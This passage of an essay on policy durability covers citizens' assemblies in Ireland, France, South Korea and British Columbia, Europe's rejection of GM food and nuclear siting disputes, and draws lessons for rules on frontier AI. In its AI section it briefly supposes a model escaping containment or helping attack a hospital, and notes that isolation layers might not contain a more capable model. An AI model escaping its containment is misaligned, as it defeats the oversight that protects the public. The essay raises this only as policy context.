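The assembly probably had more effect on politicians. Irish parties had avoided the issue of abortion for decades. After the assembly voted, a parliamentary committee spent the autumn on its report, and within months parliament had debated the committee's conclusions and passed a referendum bill. The members had shown politicians that a varied group of voters could discuss abortion calmly and support a liberal law.

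The Irish public also knew the assembly unusually well. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a survey in which around two thirds of voters had heard of it and about half could identify basic features such as random selection.

A second assembly, on gender equality, was less successful. In 2021, it recommended that the constitution protect families not based on marriage. It also recommended replacing a clause about women's "duties in the home" with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. In March 2024, voters rejected the amendment on families by 67.7% to 32.3% and the one on care by 73.9% to 26.1%, although nearly all the large parties supported both.

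These defeats don't clearly show that voters rejected the assembly's advice, because the government had rewritten it. The care amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and it left out the wider community. Some disability campaigners opposed it because they wanted a stronger duty. Other voters complained that nobody could tell them what the proposed "durable relationships" would cover. The assembly's members had never agreed to this wording, so their endorsement could not reassure people about it.

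### France's promise to its climate convention

In the winter of 2018, a planned rise in fuel tax set off months of "yellow vest" protests in France. President Emmanuel Macron responded by asking 150 people, chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. He promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or to the officials who could carry them out. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, followed the assembly through nine months of meetings, which cost €6.7 million.

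Members approved 149 measures, grouped into 43 blocks. All but one block won at least 85% of the vote. The exception, which would have cut the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometers an hour, won 60%. These margins make agreement look stronger than it was, because members could not reject one measure without rejecting the others in its block, and each had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures.

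Estimates of how many people knew about the convention vary widely. In *Getting Climate Citizens' Assemblies Right*, Mellier and Wilson (2020) cite a June 2020 poll for a network of climate groups in which 70% of French people had heard of the convention, and report that 62% supported most of its measures. In the academic survey that Giraudet and colleagues used, 22% knew about the convention that spring and 42% in the autumn. Perhaps that survey didn't count people who only vaguely remembered the name.

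That survey, of about 1,000 people in each round, also found more support for the measures than trust in the people who wrote them. Of the measures considered for a referendum, each one the survey tested had more than 65% support. But among people who knew about the convention, 74% doubted that its members represented the population, and in the full autumn sample only 28% trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues. Even so, 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws. People who distrust politicians may like such a veto regardless of who holds it.

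Members distrusted the public in turn. They could have asked for referendums on most of their measures, but 60% to 80% of members voted against doing so. Some argued that other voters were not as "enlightened" as they had become, though they had been ordinary members of the public nine months earlier. This argument is very close to the attitude Lafont objects to. Others feared that people would use a referendum to punish Macron, or dreaded having to campaign.

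Macron immediately rejected three measures: the lower speed limit, a 4% tax on company dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. The government then weakened many others. Members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, so it affected only a few routes. Members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 gave it zero, and seem to have done so on many measures regardless of how much the government had done.

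Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, treats the convention as a warning about promises a state cannot keep. By his count, cited by Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and weakened or changed another 37%. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found a more favorable result, with 20% having taken effect as written and 51% in modified form. The government had four more years to act before the second count, and any such count depends on how much a measure can change before it is considered a different one.

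Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government was more likely to accept incentives than regulations, and detailed proposals than vague ones. A government might respond to an assembly on frontier AI in the same way, funding the safety research it recommends but rejecting the tests that would delay a release.

### Two reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after promising to scrap two nuclear reactors that were under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By the time he took office, the builders had finished more than a quarter of the work and spent about $1.4 billion. He paused construction and let a panel of citizens decide.

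The commission in charge invited 500 people, of whom 471 took part to the end. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, the commission mailed participants a 70-page briefing book. The commission wrote two chapters, and supporters and opponents of the reactors wrote one each. After a month of study, participants spent three days together in October and then answered a final questionnaire.

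In the commission's first survey, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. By the start of the final weekend, support for finishing them had reached 44.7%. At the end, when participants had to choose, 59.5% wanted to go ahead and 40.5% did not (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). On balance, nearly two thirds of the undecided share went to the side that wanted to finish. With 471 participants, the margin of error was about four points, so the majority was unlikely to be due to chance.

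Moon accepted the result within days and asked people who had supported his promise to respect the result too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticized the short time for deliberation and the neglect of people living near the plant, but still expected the panel to become an important precedent. The government also set up a group of local residents to monitor the construction, which was in its fifth year in 2022, Asia Business Daily reported.

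The panel's other main conclusion, that South Korea should reduce its use of nuclear power, did not last as well. It had the support of 53% of participants, and Moon cited it when he continued the phase-out. His government closed an old reactor at Wolseong and suspended two planned ones, Shin-Hanul 3 and 4 (Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*). Yoon Suk Yeol abandoned the phase-out after winning the presidency in 2022, and the regulator approved construction of Shin-Hanul 3 and 4 in 2024.

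Shin-Kori 5 and 6 survived the change of government partly because Yoon favored nuclear power, and because each month of construction made them more expensive to stop. Neither reason protected the general preference for less nuclear power. A law on testing AI models would resemble the phase-out more than the reactors, since a new majority could repeal it with little immediate loss.

### What people say when they lose

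None of these cases can show what would have happened without an assembly. Researchers can isolate an assembly's effect in experiments by giving similar people different accounts of how a government reached a decision.

Germann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21. They first asked whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week in place of most other benefits. Each person then read that Ireland had decided the opposite of what they wanted. In some versions parliament made the decision, and in others voters did in a referendum. A citizens' assembly had either played no part, recommended what the person wanted, or recommended against it. Everyone rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result from 0 to 10.

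| Change in the story | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly took part and the final decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly took part and the final decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| A referendum replaced the vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The assembly increased acceptance even among people who disliked the result. People thought the process fairest when the assembly recommended an outcome they opposed and that outcome was adopted, perhaps because a group of people like them had considered the matter and disagreed. But the increase in acceptance was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a referendum increased it twice as much.

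When the decision went against the assembly's advice, people who agreed with the assembly were neither more nor less willing to accept the decision than if there had been no assembly. That is somewhat reassuring for governments that want to ask for advice without promising to follow it. It made no clear difference whether parliament or the voters had overruled the assembly.

Most of the gain in acceptance came from people with little trust in politicians. This could make assemblies useful on AI, because many Americans doubt that their government can regulate it. But the researchers had just explained to everyone in the experiment what a citizens' assembly is, and many people outside it would not know. If only half the public knew about an assembly and the rest were unaffected, the average gain would fall from 0.58 to 0.29 points out of ten.

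Parliament can also get advice from experts, public meetings, written consultations, polls and interest groups. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared these with assemblies in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate than no advice did, but experts and consultations had a larger effect. Only polls made decisions seem less legitimate. As in Ireland, people on the losing side thought better of a process that included advice, but this time they were no more willing to accept the outcome.

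Graham's result supports the case for leaving AI policy to experts, at least on perceived legitimacy. It also suggests that a government could gain as much approval from a written consultation as from an assembly, even one that barely changed the draft, as in Colombia's consultation, because people can think a process fair without knowing whether anyone considered the public's input.

Graham found that an assembly's advice added nothing when a referendum made the final decision. In Germann and colleagues' Irish experiment, an assembly whose advice was followed added 1.24 points to fairness ratings when parliament decided and about 0.64 when voters did, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both experiments suggest that an assembly helps most when ordinary people have no other say in the decision.

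An assembly's perceived legitimacy also depends on how closely its members resemble the public. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a separate experiment with 1,308 people, in which even minor biases in membership substantially reduced the gain in perceived legitimacy, and larger ones could eliminate it. Real assemblies nearly always have some bias, as the Swiss one on AI did, and opponents of their proposals can easily point it out.

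### Whether the public learns anything

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which convenes panels on ballot measures, depends less on other voters' acceptance because those voters still decide each measure. A panel could do its job well even if voters went against its advice, as long as they learned something from it.

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 such reviews held between 2010 and 2018, most of them in Oregon and other American states. The experiments tested 10,872 registered voters on facts about the ballot measures. Voters who had read the panel's statement knew more than those who had not, and there was little sign that they accepted only the facts that suited their side. This comparison is good evidence that a page written by two dozen strangers can inform other voters.

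The effect was larger among people who had more faith in deliberation. In the Irish experiment, people with little trust in politicians responded most. These findings are compatible, since someone may distrust politicians and still trust a group of fellow citizens. But people who distrust both would probably learn less from a panel's statement, and a citizens' assembly on AI might have trouble persuading them.

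Reading the statement can also change votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* reports an online experiment in which reading it affected voters' knowledge, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey of real voters gave more mixed results. This is unsurprising, because people in the experiment were shown the statement, while voters at home had to find it in a thick pamphlet.

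### What the successful assemblies had in common

| Assembly | What politicians had promised | What the public knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | A referendum, with a 60% threshold | About half had heard of the assembly in early 2005, and few understood its proposal | A near miss in 2005 and a clear defeat in 2009 |
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–17 | A parliamentary committee would examine the report | About two thirds had heard of it | Voters lifted the ban, and the change has lasted |
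| Ireland, gender equality, 2020–21 | Parliament would consider the report | Voters saw amendments that the government had reworded | Voters rejected both amendments |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | Proposals would go forward "without filter" | Between 42% and 70% knew of it, depending on the survey | A fifth took effect as written and about half in modified form |
| South Korea, 2017 | The president would respect the result | The dispute was national news for three months | The president let construction resume, and his successor let it continue |

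The Irish assembly on abortion and the Korean panel both dealt with a yes-or-no question. In both cases, politicians acted within about a year, while people still remembered the assembly, and put into effect something close to what its members had recommended. The assembly on gender equality had neither a prompt response nor a close match to its recommendations. British Columbia's assembly had both in 2005, but only the close match in 2009, when its report was more than four years old.

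Publicity seems necessary but not enough. Ontario copied British Columbia's assembly, but its media paid less attention, and only 37% of voters backed the resulting proposal in 2007. France's convention was much better known than most, but the government still changed or dropped most of its proposals. Macron made the boldest promise, and it led to the greatest disappointment. He had committed himself to proposals that nobody had yet written, whereas Moon knew that the panel could give only two answers, and he could accept either.

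A list of conditions drawn from five assemblies is weak evidence. Ireland and South Korea had other things in common, such as a leader who wanted someone else to settle a difficult issue. South Korea's assembly let Moon drop a costly promise without simply breaking it, and Ireland's gave time to a government whose members disagreed about abortion. An assembly that reached an inconvenient conclusion might have fared much worse in either country, however well its organizers had planned it.

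These are also among the best-known assemblies in the world, partly because they led to results. Giraudet and colleagues note that researchers have studied nearly 200 such groups and that most have had little effect, with politicians picking the recommendations they like. If a government adopts only what it already wanted, the assembly appears successful but has changed nothing. There is some evidence that the French convention did more than this, because Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its recommendations had not been part of political debate before it met.

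Governments also decide whether to hold an assembly at all. In November 2025, the Special Committee on Democratic and Electoral Reform's *Toward a Stronger Democracy in BC* (2025) recommended that British Columbia, which held the first of these assemblies, consider a new one on its voting system. Premier David Eby refused the following month, according to Assalaarachchi's *Premier Eby rejects further discussion on proportional representation* (2026). He told The Tyee (2026) that he had "absolutely no appetite to go back to voters one more time".

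## GM crops: whether European rejection came from ignorance

European shoppers rejected genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s without waiting for a government to ask their opinion, and supermarkets and governments soon followed them. Many scientists and officials blamed the public's ignorance of genetics. Their critics thought people had noticed something real about how companies and regulators behaved. The disagreement matters for AI because teaching people about the technology is likely to help only if the first explanation is right.

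### How Europe came to reject GM food

In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labeled cans of paste made from GM tomatoes. It cost less than ordinary paste and sold well. That March, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Two weeks later, the European Commission approved imports of a GM soybean that the American company Monsanto had designed to survive its weedkiller.

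The first shipments of GM soy arrived in November. American traders had mixed GM and ordinary beans, and many processed foods contain soy, so most people could not tell whether they were eating the GM kind. Greenpeace began a campaign across Europe, and the French newspaper *Libération* warned on its front page of "mad soya". In December, the Commission announced that it would also approve a maize that makes its own insecticide, although France had been the only member state willing to vote for it.

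Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) report in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* that Austria and Luxembourg then banned the maize. France, which had supported the crop, refused to let its farmers grow it, then allowed it after a change of government, until its highest administrative court suspended the permission. Marris and colleagues think that these contradictory decisions largely started the French controversy and that campaigners then made use of them.

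Britain stayed fairly calm for longer. In August 1998, the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society later judged his experiment badly flawed, but GM food dominated the news for months in 1999. Customers phoned the supermarkets in large numbers, and by July several large chains had withdrawn products with GM ingredients.

The EU approved no new GM crops after April 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block any more. During this halt, which lasted until May 2004, the EU rewrote its law. A 2001 directive required fuller assessments of environmental risk and limited approvals to ten years at a time. Regulations passed in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and label nearly all food made from them. In 2015, after years of deadlocked votes, the EU let each country ban GM cultivation for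 reasons other than safety. Seventeen countries and regions of two others did so within months, but Spain kept growing insect-resistant maize.

The newest law loosens the rules for methods such as gene editing. It covers plants in which breeders have altered existing genes or added genes from a plant that could have crossed with them naturally. The European Commission says the law entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028. A plant will need only a check that it qualifies if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Companies will have to label the seed of these plants but not the food made from them, according to the Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*.

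Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at the European Parliament's request, edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticide cannot use the easier route either. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia's government and a German association of organic plant breeders have already filed separate lawsuits against the EU over the new rules.

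### Do ordinary tomatoes contain genes?

The most popular evidence for public ignorance came from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. In 1999, interviewers asked people whether it was true that "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do". About 35% correctly said no, 35% said yes and 30% did not know. Marris and colleagues often heard officials and scientists say that 70% of the population believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes. Those officials and scientists had apparently counted the people who didn't know as believing it too.

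Even 35% is a lot of people, and the mistake could easily make GM food frightening. Someone who thinks genes are a substance companies add to tomatoes has reason to avoid those tomatoes.

Derek Burke, a biochemist who had chaired the committee that assessed Britain's first GM foods, thought the media and campaign groups had decided the British debate, and that they had distorted the facts and misled the public. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, quotes his view of the debate in a hostile account, *Burke's opinions based in ignorance, research shows* (2004).

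His explanation fits the timing better than ignorance alone does. About the same share of Europeans answered the tomato question correctly in 1996 and 1999, but Gaskell and colleagues (2000) found in *Biotechnology and the European public* that opposition to GM food had grown by 1999. Unchanged knowledge cannot explain that growth, but press coverage and campaigning, which had both increased, could.

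However, Gaskell and colleagues also found that Europeans still supported medical uses of the same technology. People who feared genes themselves would presumably fear them in medicine too, though they might accept more risk when ill. If campaigners had simply frightened people about gene technology, the fear would probably have spread to its medical uses.

Learning more did not reliably make people like GM food either. GMWatch's *CropGen report highlights absence of evidence on food safety* (2001) reproduces a Friends of the Earth campaigner's notes on a 2001 Eurobarometer. According to those notes, people who knew more were more favorable to other areas of science but not to GM crops. Fernbach and colleagues later found that the strongest opponents in the United States, France and Germany know the least. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if the strongest opponents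 are often badly informed while many well-informed people have milder doubts.

### What people asked when researchers listened

Marris and colleagues' study, known as PABE, let people explain their views on GM crops. Brian Wynne, who had earlier studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, coordinated it. From September 1998 to late 1999, the researchers held 70 two-hour discussions with 55 groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The 432 participants included churchgoers, parents of young children, unemployed people and people with scientific training. Facilitators started with food and farming in general, told the groups little about GM crops and let them bring up whatever they thought relevant.

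Most participants knew little about genetics and readily admitted it. Some assumed that the tasteless tomatoes in supermarkets were already GM. But few of their objections depended on such mistakes. They asked who would benefit from GM crops, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told them before the food went on sale. They also asked who would be responsible if the experts were wrong.

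Teaching the participants genetics would not answer any of those questions. They assumed that nobody can foresee every effect of a new crop, so they did not demand zero risk, but they objected when officials denied the uncertainty. They also knew useful things from ordinary life, including that bees carry pollen between fields and that pests become resistant to poisons. Early official assessments left out some of the questions they raised, such as harm to insects other than the pest, and scientists took these up later.

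Participants constantly brought up BSE and described it as typical, along with pollution, pesticides and other food scandals. From all of these, they had concluded that authorities act late, that inspectors lack money and that companies do not always follow the rules, and they expected the same with GM crops. Officials, by contrast, tended to think BSE had destroyed the public's trust in regulators.

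PABE has weaknesses as a test of the two explanations. The groups were not a representative sample, and in Spain and in Germany they all came from one region of the country. The researchers' original proposal listed past "untrustworthy behaviour" as a possible influence. Near the end of many discussions, facilitators also presented stock arguments from a regulator, a GM company and an environmental group, which invited participants to talk about institutions. Marris and colleagues considered whether using the same approach in all five countries had made the results so similar, but rejected the idea, partly because participants were free to raise other subjects. That is only partly reassuring, and people can also give thoughtful reasons for a dislike that began with a headline.

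The similarity across countries also weakens the distrust explanation. Participants in Catalonia asked much the same questions as those in Britain and France, but Spain had little public controversy, and its farmers were already growing GM maize. If distrust alone led to rejection, Spain should have rejected the crop too.

A later survey supports the same conclusion. Nanowerk News' *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) reports that the 1990s crisis of confidence in technology and regulation was no longer dominant by 2010, but views on GM food remained entrenched. Distrust may have helped start the opposition without being necessary to sustain it.

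### Why the same crops succeeded in the United States

American farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and for more than a decade GM varieties have covered over 90% of the US land planted with each crop. Yet Americans did not know much more about GM food than Europeans did, which is evidence against the idea that Europeans rejected it out of ignorance.

"Worlds Apart?" (Gaskell et al., 1999) found that Europeans did slightly better than Americans on textbook biology. William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University found in 2013 that only 43% of Americans knew that shops sold GM food, and 26% thought they had ever eaten any. In a January 2015 Oklahoma State University survey, about 80% of respondents supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is nearly all food.

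Americans did not particularly like GM food either. In a survey from the early 2000s, Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans thought it good to alter fruits and vegetables scientifically, the highest share in the seven countries where it asked. Among Germans, 81% took a negative view, as did 74% of Italians. The Non-GMO Report's *Surveys show similar views among Americans and Europeans toward genetically modified foods* describes an American poll in which 90% wanted labels on GM food. In the same poll, 48% said they would not buy fresh vegetables labeled as GM, so many Americans were eating something they said they would refuse.

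The two places differed in several other ways.

| | Most of Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in regulators | BSE and other scandals had weakened it just before GM soy arrived. | In the 1990s, most people said they would believe federal agencies on safety. |
| Visibility | The first imports were front-page news in some countries. | GM ingredients entered processed food with little publicity. |
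| Labels | The EU required some from 1997 and many more from 2004. | There was no national requirement until 2022. |
| Organized opposition | Greenpeace, consumer groups, some farmers' unions and Green parties campaigned, and supermarkets gave way. | Campaign groups were weaker, and most large farm and food organizations supported the crops. |

Trust probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much. In the poll that The Non-GMO Report describes, 63% of Americans agreed that the government lacked the tools to regulate GM food properly. People tend to agree with such statements, so the figure may overstate distrust, but it is not evidence of deep confidence.

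The United States also had a food scandal in 2000, when campaigners found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Companies recalled about 300 products, but the public did not turn against GM food. Americans may have trusted the authorities to deal with the problem. Worried shoppers may also have had little choice, because other GM food was not labelled.

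Whether customers can tell that a food is GM explains more of the pattern. American companies often dropped a GM food when they expected customers to notice it. Monsanto stopped selling a GM potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers rejected it. Europeans mostly avoid food they can recognize as GM, but they routinely eat meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed. Europe's farm animals eat millions of tons of imported GM soy every year, and shops do not have to label the resulting products as coming from GM-fed animals.

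British shoppers bought the labeled GM tomato paste until the controversy of 1999, so recognizing the food was not enough to make them refuse it. They stopped buying the paste when newspapers and campaigners gave them a reason to. In the United States and Spain, farmers had planted GM crops before any large campaign began, so they already had an interest in keeping the crops.

American campaigners also found that public support does not guarantee a law, even when nearly everyone backs the idea in polls. In 2012, Californians voted on whether to require labels on GM food. Early polls showed a large lead for the measure, but opponents spent about $46 million, warned that it would raise food prices and called it badly written. It lost with just under 49% of the vote. Labeling measures in Washington, Oregon and Colorado failed over the next two years.

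### Britain asks its public

The British government held a national debate called "GM Nation?" in 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. An independent board ran it on a budget of about £500,000. The board first held workshops with ordinary people to find out which questions they wanted to discuss. In June and July, about 675 meetings took place around the country, from large regional events to small gatherings that local groups arranged. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a feedback form, on paper or online.

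The board expected committed opponents to turn up in large numbers, so it also recruited 77 people from a range of backgrounds and divided them into ten groups. Separately, Tom Horlick-Jones, Nick Pidgeon and other academics evaluating the debate surveyed the wider public.

| Who answered | How they came to take part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people who returned feedback forms | They chose to | 54% never wanted GM crops in British fields |
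| 77 people in the recruited groups | Recruiters invited a cross-section of the public | They were less hostile and less certain at first, and more opposed by the end |
| 1,363 people in the evaluators' survey | Pollsters selected a representative sample | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and most of the others took neither side |

An open consultation can badly misrepresent the public. The feedback forms and the survey both showed more opponents than supporters, but the forms made the country look much more hostile than it was. About seven in ten people surveyed had never heard of the debate.

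The recruited groups are more direct evidence of whether ignorance caused the opposition. They met once, spent about two weeks researching GM crops on their own, and met again. By the second meeting, they were more willing to accept that GM crops might help medicine or poor countries, but also more worried about the risks and more doubtful that anyone knew the long-term effects. The board concluded that attitudes harden as people learn more about GM crops, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

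That conclusion is too strong for a study of 77 people with no control group. The participants also chose their own reading during a summer of critical press coverage. The students in McPhetres and colleagues' course came to like GM food more after studying how genetic modification works, whereas the British groups had followed a public argument about whether to allow it.

The debate had little visible effect on policy. In March 2004, the government said there was no scientific case for either a blanket ban or a blanket approval. It opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had found that growing them was worse for farmland wildlife, and it agreed to let farmers grow a GM maize under certain conditions. These decisions followed the trial results rather than the views of the 54% who never wanted GM crops. Many participants had suspected that the government would do as it pleased,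 and the decision on maize seemed to confirm their suspicion.

They got much of what they wanted anyway. Within weeks, the chemical company Bayer gave up on the maize, saying the government's conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially. GM crops also needed buyers, and by 2004 British supermarkets had been avoiding GM ingredients for nearly five years.

### What happened when Vermont required labels

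Opponents of mandatory labels in the United States often argued that a label would look like a warning and frighten people away from safe food. Vermont's labeling law made it possible to test this claim. On July 1, 2016, Vermont became the first state to require companies to label GM food, in plain words such as "produced with genetic engineering". President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's at the end of that month, but many products already carried the labels.

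In "Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food" (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of Vermonters from before and after the labels appeared with surveys of people elsewhere in the United States, who served as a control group. In an invented example, if average opposition fell from 4.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale in Vermont but rose from 3.0 to 3.1 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the labels would be a fall of 0.8 points, which is the 0.7-point fall in Vermont plus the 0.1-point rise elsewhere.

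Kolodinsky and Lusk estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food in Vermont by 19%. They suggest that labels gave people a feeling of control. Vermonters may also have been reassured to find the labels on brands they had eaten for years.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one small state. The Vermont and national figures came from separate surveys, and something else could have changed opinion in Vermont at the same time. For example, opposition there might have fallen because campaigners had won and stopped campaigning. But the result is still strong evidence against the prediction that labels would cause alarm. It also supports PABE's finding that people objected partly to having no choice, since labels give people a choice without increasing their knowledge of genetics.

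European labels do not seem to have had the same effect. By the time the stricter rules applied in 2004, supermarkets had removed most GM ingredients, so shoppers rarely saw a label on something they already ate. Companies had a good reason to change their recipes rather than label their products. People may find a label reassuring on familiar food but read it as a warning on food that is new and already controversial.

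The new EU law on gene editing will test this from July 2028, when shops will be able to sell many edited foods without a label. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austrian producers of GM-free food, objects that most of these products will be exempt from labeling and traceability rules, depriving consumers of a choice. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, says he fears for people's health and that the law is once again only about business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). The PABE groups raised much the same objection about who would benefit.

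Perhaps few Europeans will mind edited food this time. The title of ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* suggests as much, though ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology. GMWatch replies that European shops have sold hardly any GM food for two decades, so low concern doesn't show acceptance. I think GMWatch has the better argument. If people discover edited food and there is an uproar, the original opposition probably had a lot to do with the lack of choice. If nobody campaigns and hardly anyone notices, Europe's response will look more like that of the United States.

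### What carries over to rules on AI

Shoppers did not have to agree on a policy to reject GM food. Each could buy something else, and shops responded to lost sales and angry phone calls. People who distrust AI companies can refuse to use a chatbot, but that does not protect them from a model that escapes or helps someone attack a hospital. They need a rule for that, and somebody has to defend it for years. The rejection of GM food is therefore weak evidence that a poorly informed public can protect a regulation.

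Deadlock also affects GM crops and AI differently. EU law keeps a GM crop off the market until regulators approve it, so opponents won whenever governments could not agree. Where companies can release an AI model without prior approval, they win if legislators cannot agree. The same public distrust that stopped GM crops could prevent a new AI law, since people who doubt regulators' competence may not want to give them more power.

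But the GM dispute did produce a protective rule. The European law of 2001 to 2003 still governs crops with genes from other species, although few Europeans could describe it. It has survived many elections, steady industry pressure, and a successful World Trade Organization complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about the halt in approvals. In 2012 the large German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina because of European opposition, and the EU did not relax the law to keep it in Europe.

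This supports the view that concern and trusted guides can make a policy last. Environmental groups told people which products to refuse, and politicians learned that defending GM crops would lose them votes. It also helped that organic farmers benefited from the rule, that repealing it would have required many governments to agree, and that most European farmers managed well enough without GM seed. A rule on frontier AI may have fewer supporters with a financial interest in it, and the companies it binds would be much more important to the economy.

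The law has lasted, but some of its restrictions probably did more harm than good, given the scientific consensus that GM food is safe. They were also slow to change. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that plants from newer gene-editing methods fell under the old law. The EU took eight years to adopt a replacement, which will not apply for another two. Leicht worries that popular pressure will leave AI policy with rules that nobody dares to revise, and the GM law is a good example of that problem.

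More knowledge of genetics would probably not have prevented the dispute, but different conduct by the authorities might have made it less bitter. In a later summary of PABE, Marris and colleagues say that to regain trust, institutions would have to admit past mistakes and uncertainty, explain how they balanced different interests, and punish fraud heavily. They would have to do this for a long time, and in other fields besides GM crops. By that standard, OpenAI's admission that several layers of isolation might not contain a more capable model was a useful start, but its silence about the German wiki was the kind of behavior PABE's participants had come to expect.

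The American experience suggests that a change can go unopposed because people cannot see it, even if many would object. That is a particular danger for AI safety rules. People see chatbots every day, but a chatbot would look the same to them if a regulator quietly exempted the company behind it from testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

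## Nuclear plants and waste sites: whether local consent makes decisions last

Nuclear plants and waste sites take decades to plan and build, so they are good cases for studying whether a decision lasts longer when the people most affected have agreed to it. Nobody can build one without the neighbors finding out, whereas a regulator can exempt an AI company from a test without anyone noticing. Some governments have overruled the neighbors. Others have asked them first and accepted a refusal, an approach called consent-based siting.

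### Two plants that neighbors stopped

In 1973, the state of Baden-Württemberg in southwest Germany announced plans for a nuclear plant at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine. The state government was responsible for licensing the plant, but it also owned most of the utility that would build it. Nearby winegrowers feared that fog from the cooling towers would block the sun and spoil their grapes.

In January 1975, 55% of voters in Wyhl backed selling the land to the utility. But people in the surrounding villages and in France, just across the river, had no vote. Protesters occupied the site the day after work began that February. Police cleared them out, but about 28,000 people came to a rally a few days later, and many pushed through the fences and took the site back. They held it for most of the year and ran an adult education school there, with lectures on nuclear power. The legal dispute over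 the permit lasted until 1985, when Germany's highest administrative court ruled for the utility. By then the state government had decided it did not need the plant, and the site is now a nature reserve.

The local utility at Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, finished its nuclear plant but ran it only for low-power tests. Local officials had welcomed the project in the 1960s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. In 1983, Suffolk County decided that people could not escape along Long Island's crowded roads and refused to take part in any plan. The county had no formal veto, but an evacuation plan without its police was not very credible. The governor sided with the county. In 1989, the utility agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, and its customers spent decades paying off most of the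 roughly $6 billion cost.

Governments sometimes succeed in imposing a plant. France launched a huge nuclear program in 1974 without a vote in parliament and gave local people few ways to refuse. Protesters stopped a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, but the state utility built dozens of reactors elsewhere, and nearly all of them still run. Opponents had more ways to block a plant at Wyhl, where the courts were slow, and at Shoreham, which needed an evacuation plan. They also had an easier task than the builders, who needed every government and court to keep approving the project for a decade or more.

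### Yucca Mountain

The United States tried to impose a nuclear waste site on Nevada. Under a 1982 law, the Department of Energy was comparing places to bury spent reactor fuel, which is highly radioactive. In 1987, Congress told the department to consider only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, according to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson 2026). The other two finalists were in Texas and Washington state, the home states of the House speaker and majority leader. Nevada had one of the smallest delegations in Congress and no nuclear plants.

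Slovic, Layman and Flynn report in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* that Nevada's legislature made it illegal in 1989 to store high-level waste in the state. Federal law let the governor veto a waste site there, but Congress could override the veto by simple majorities. Governor Kenny Guinn used his veto in April 2002, and Congress had overridden it by July.

Nevada kept fighting in court and refused the project water. One of its senators, Harry Reid, who opposed the project, became Senate majority leader in 2007. President Obama's administration moved to withdraw the license application in 2010, and Congress has provided almost no money for the site since. The government had spent about $15 billion on it.

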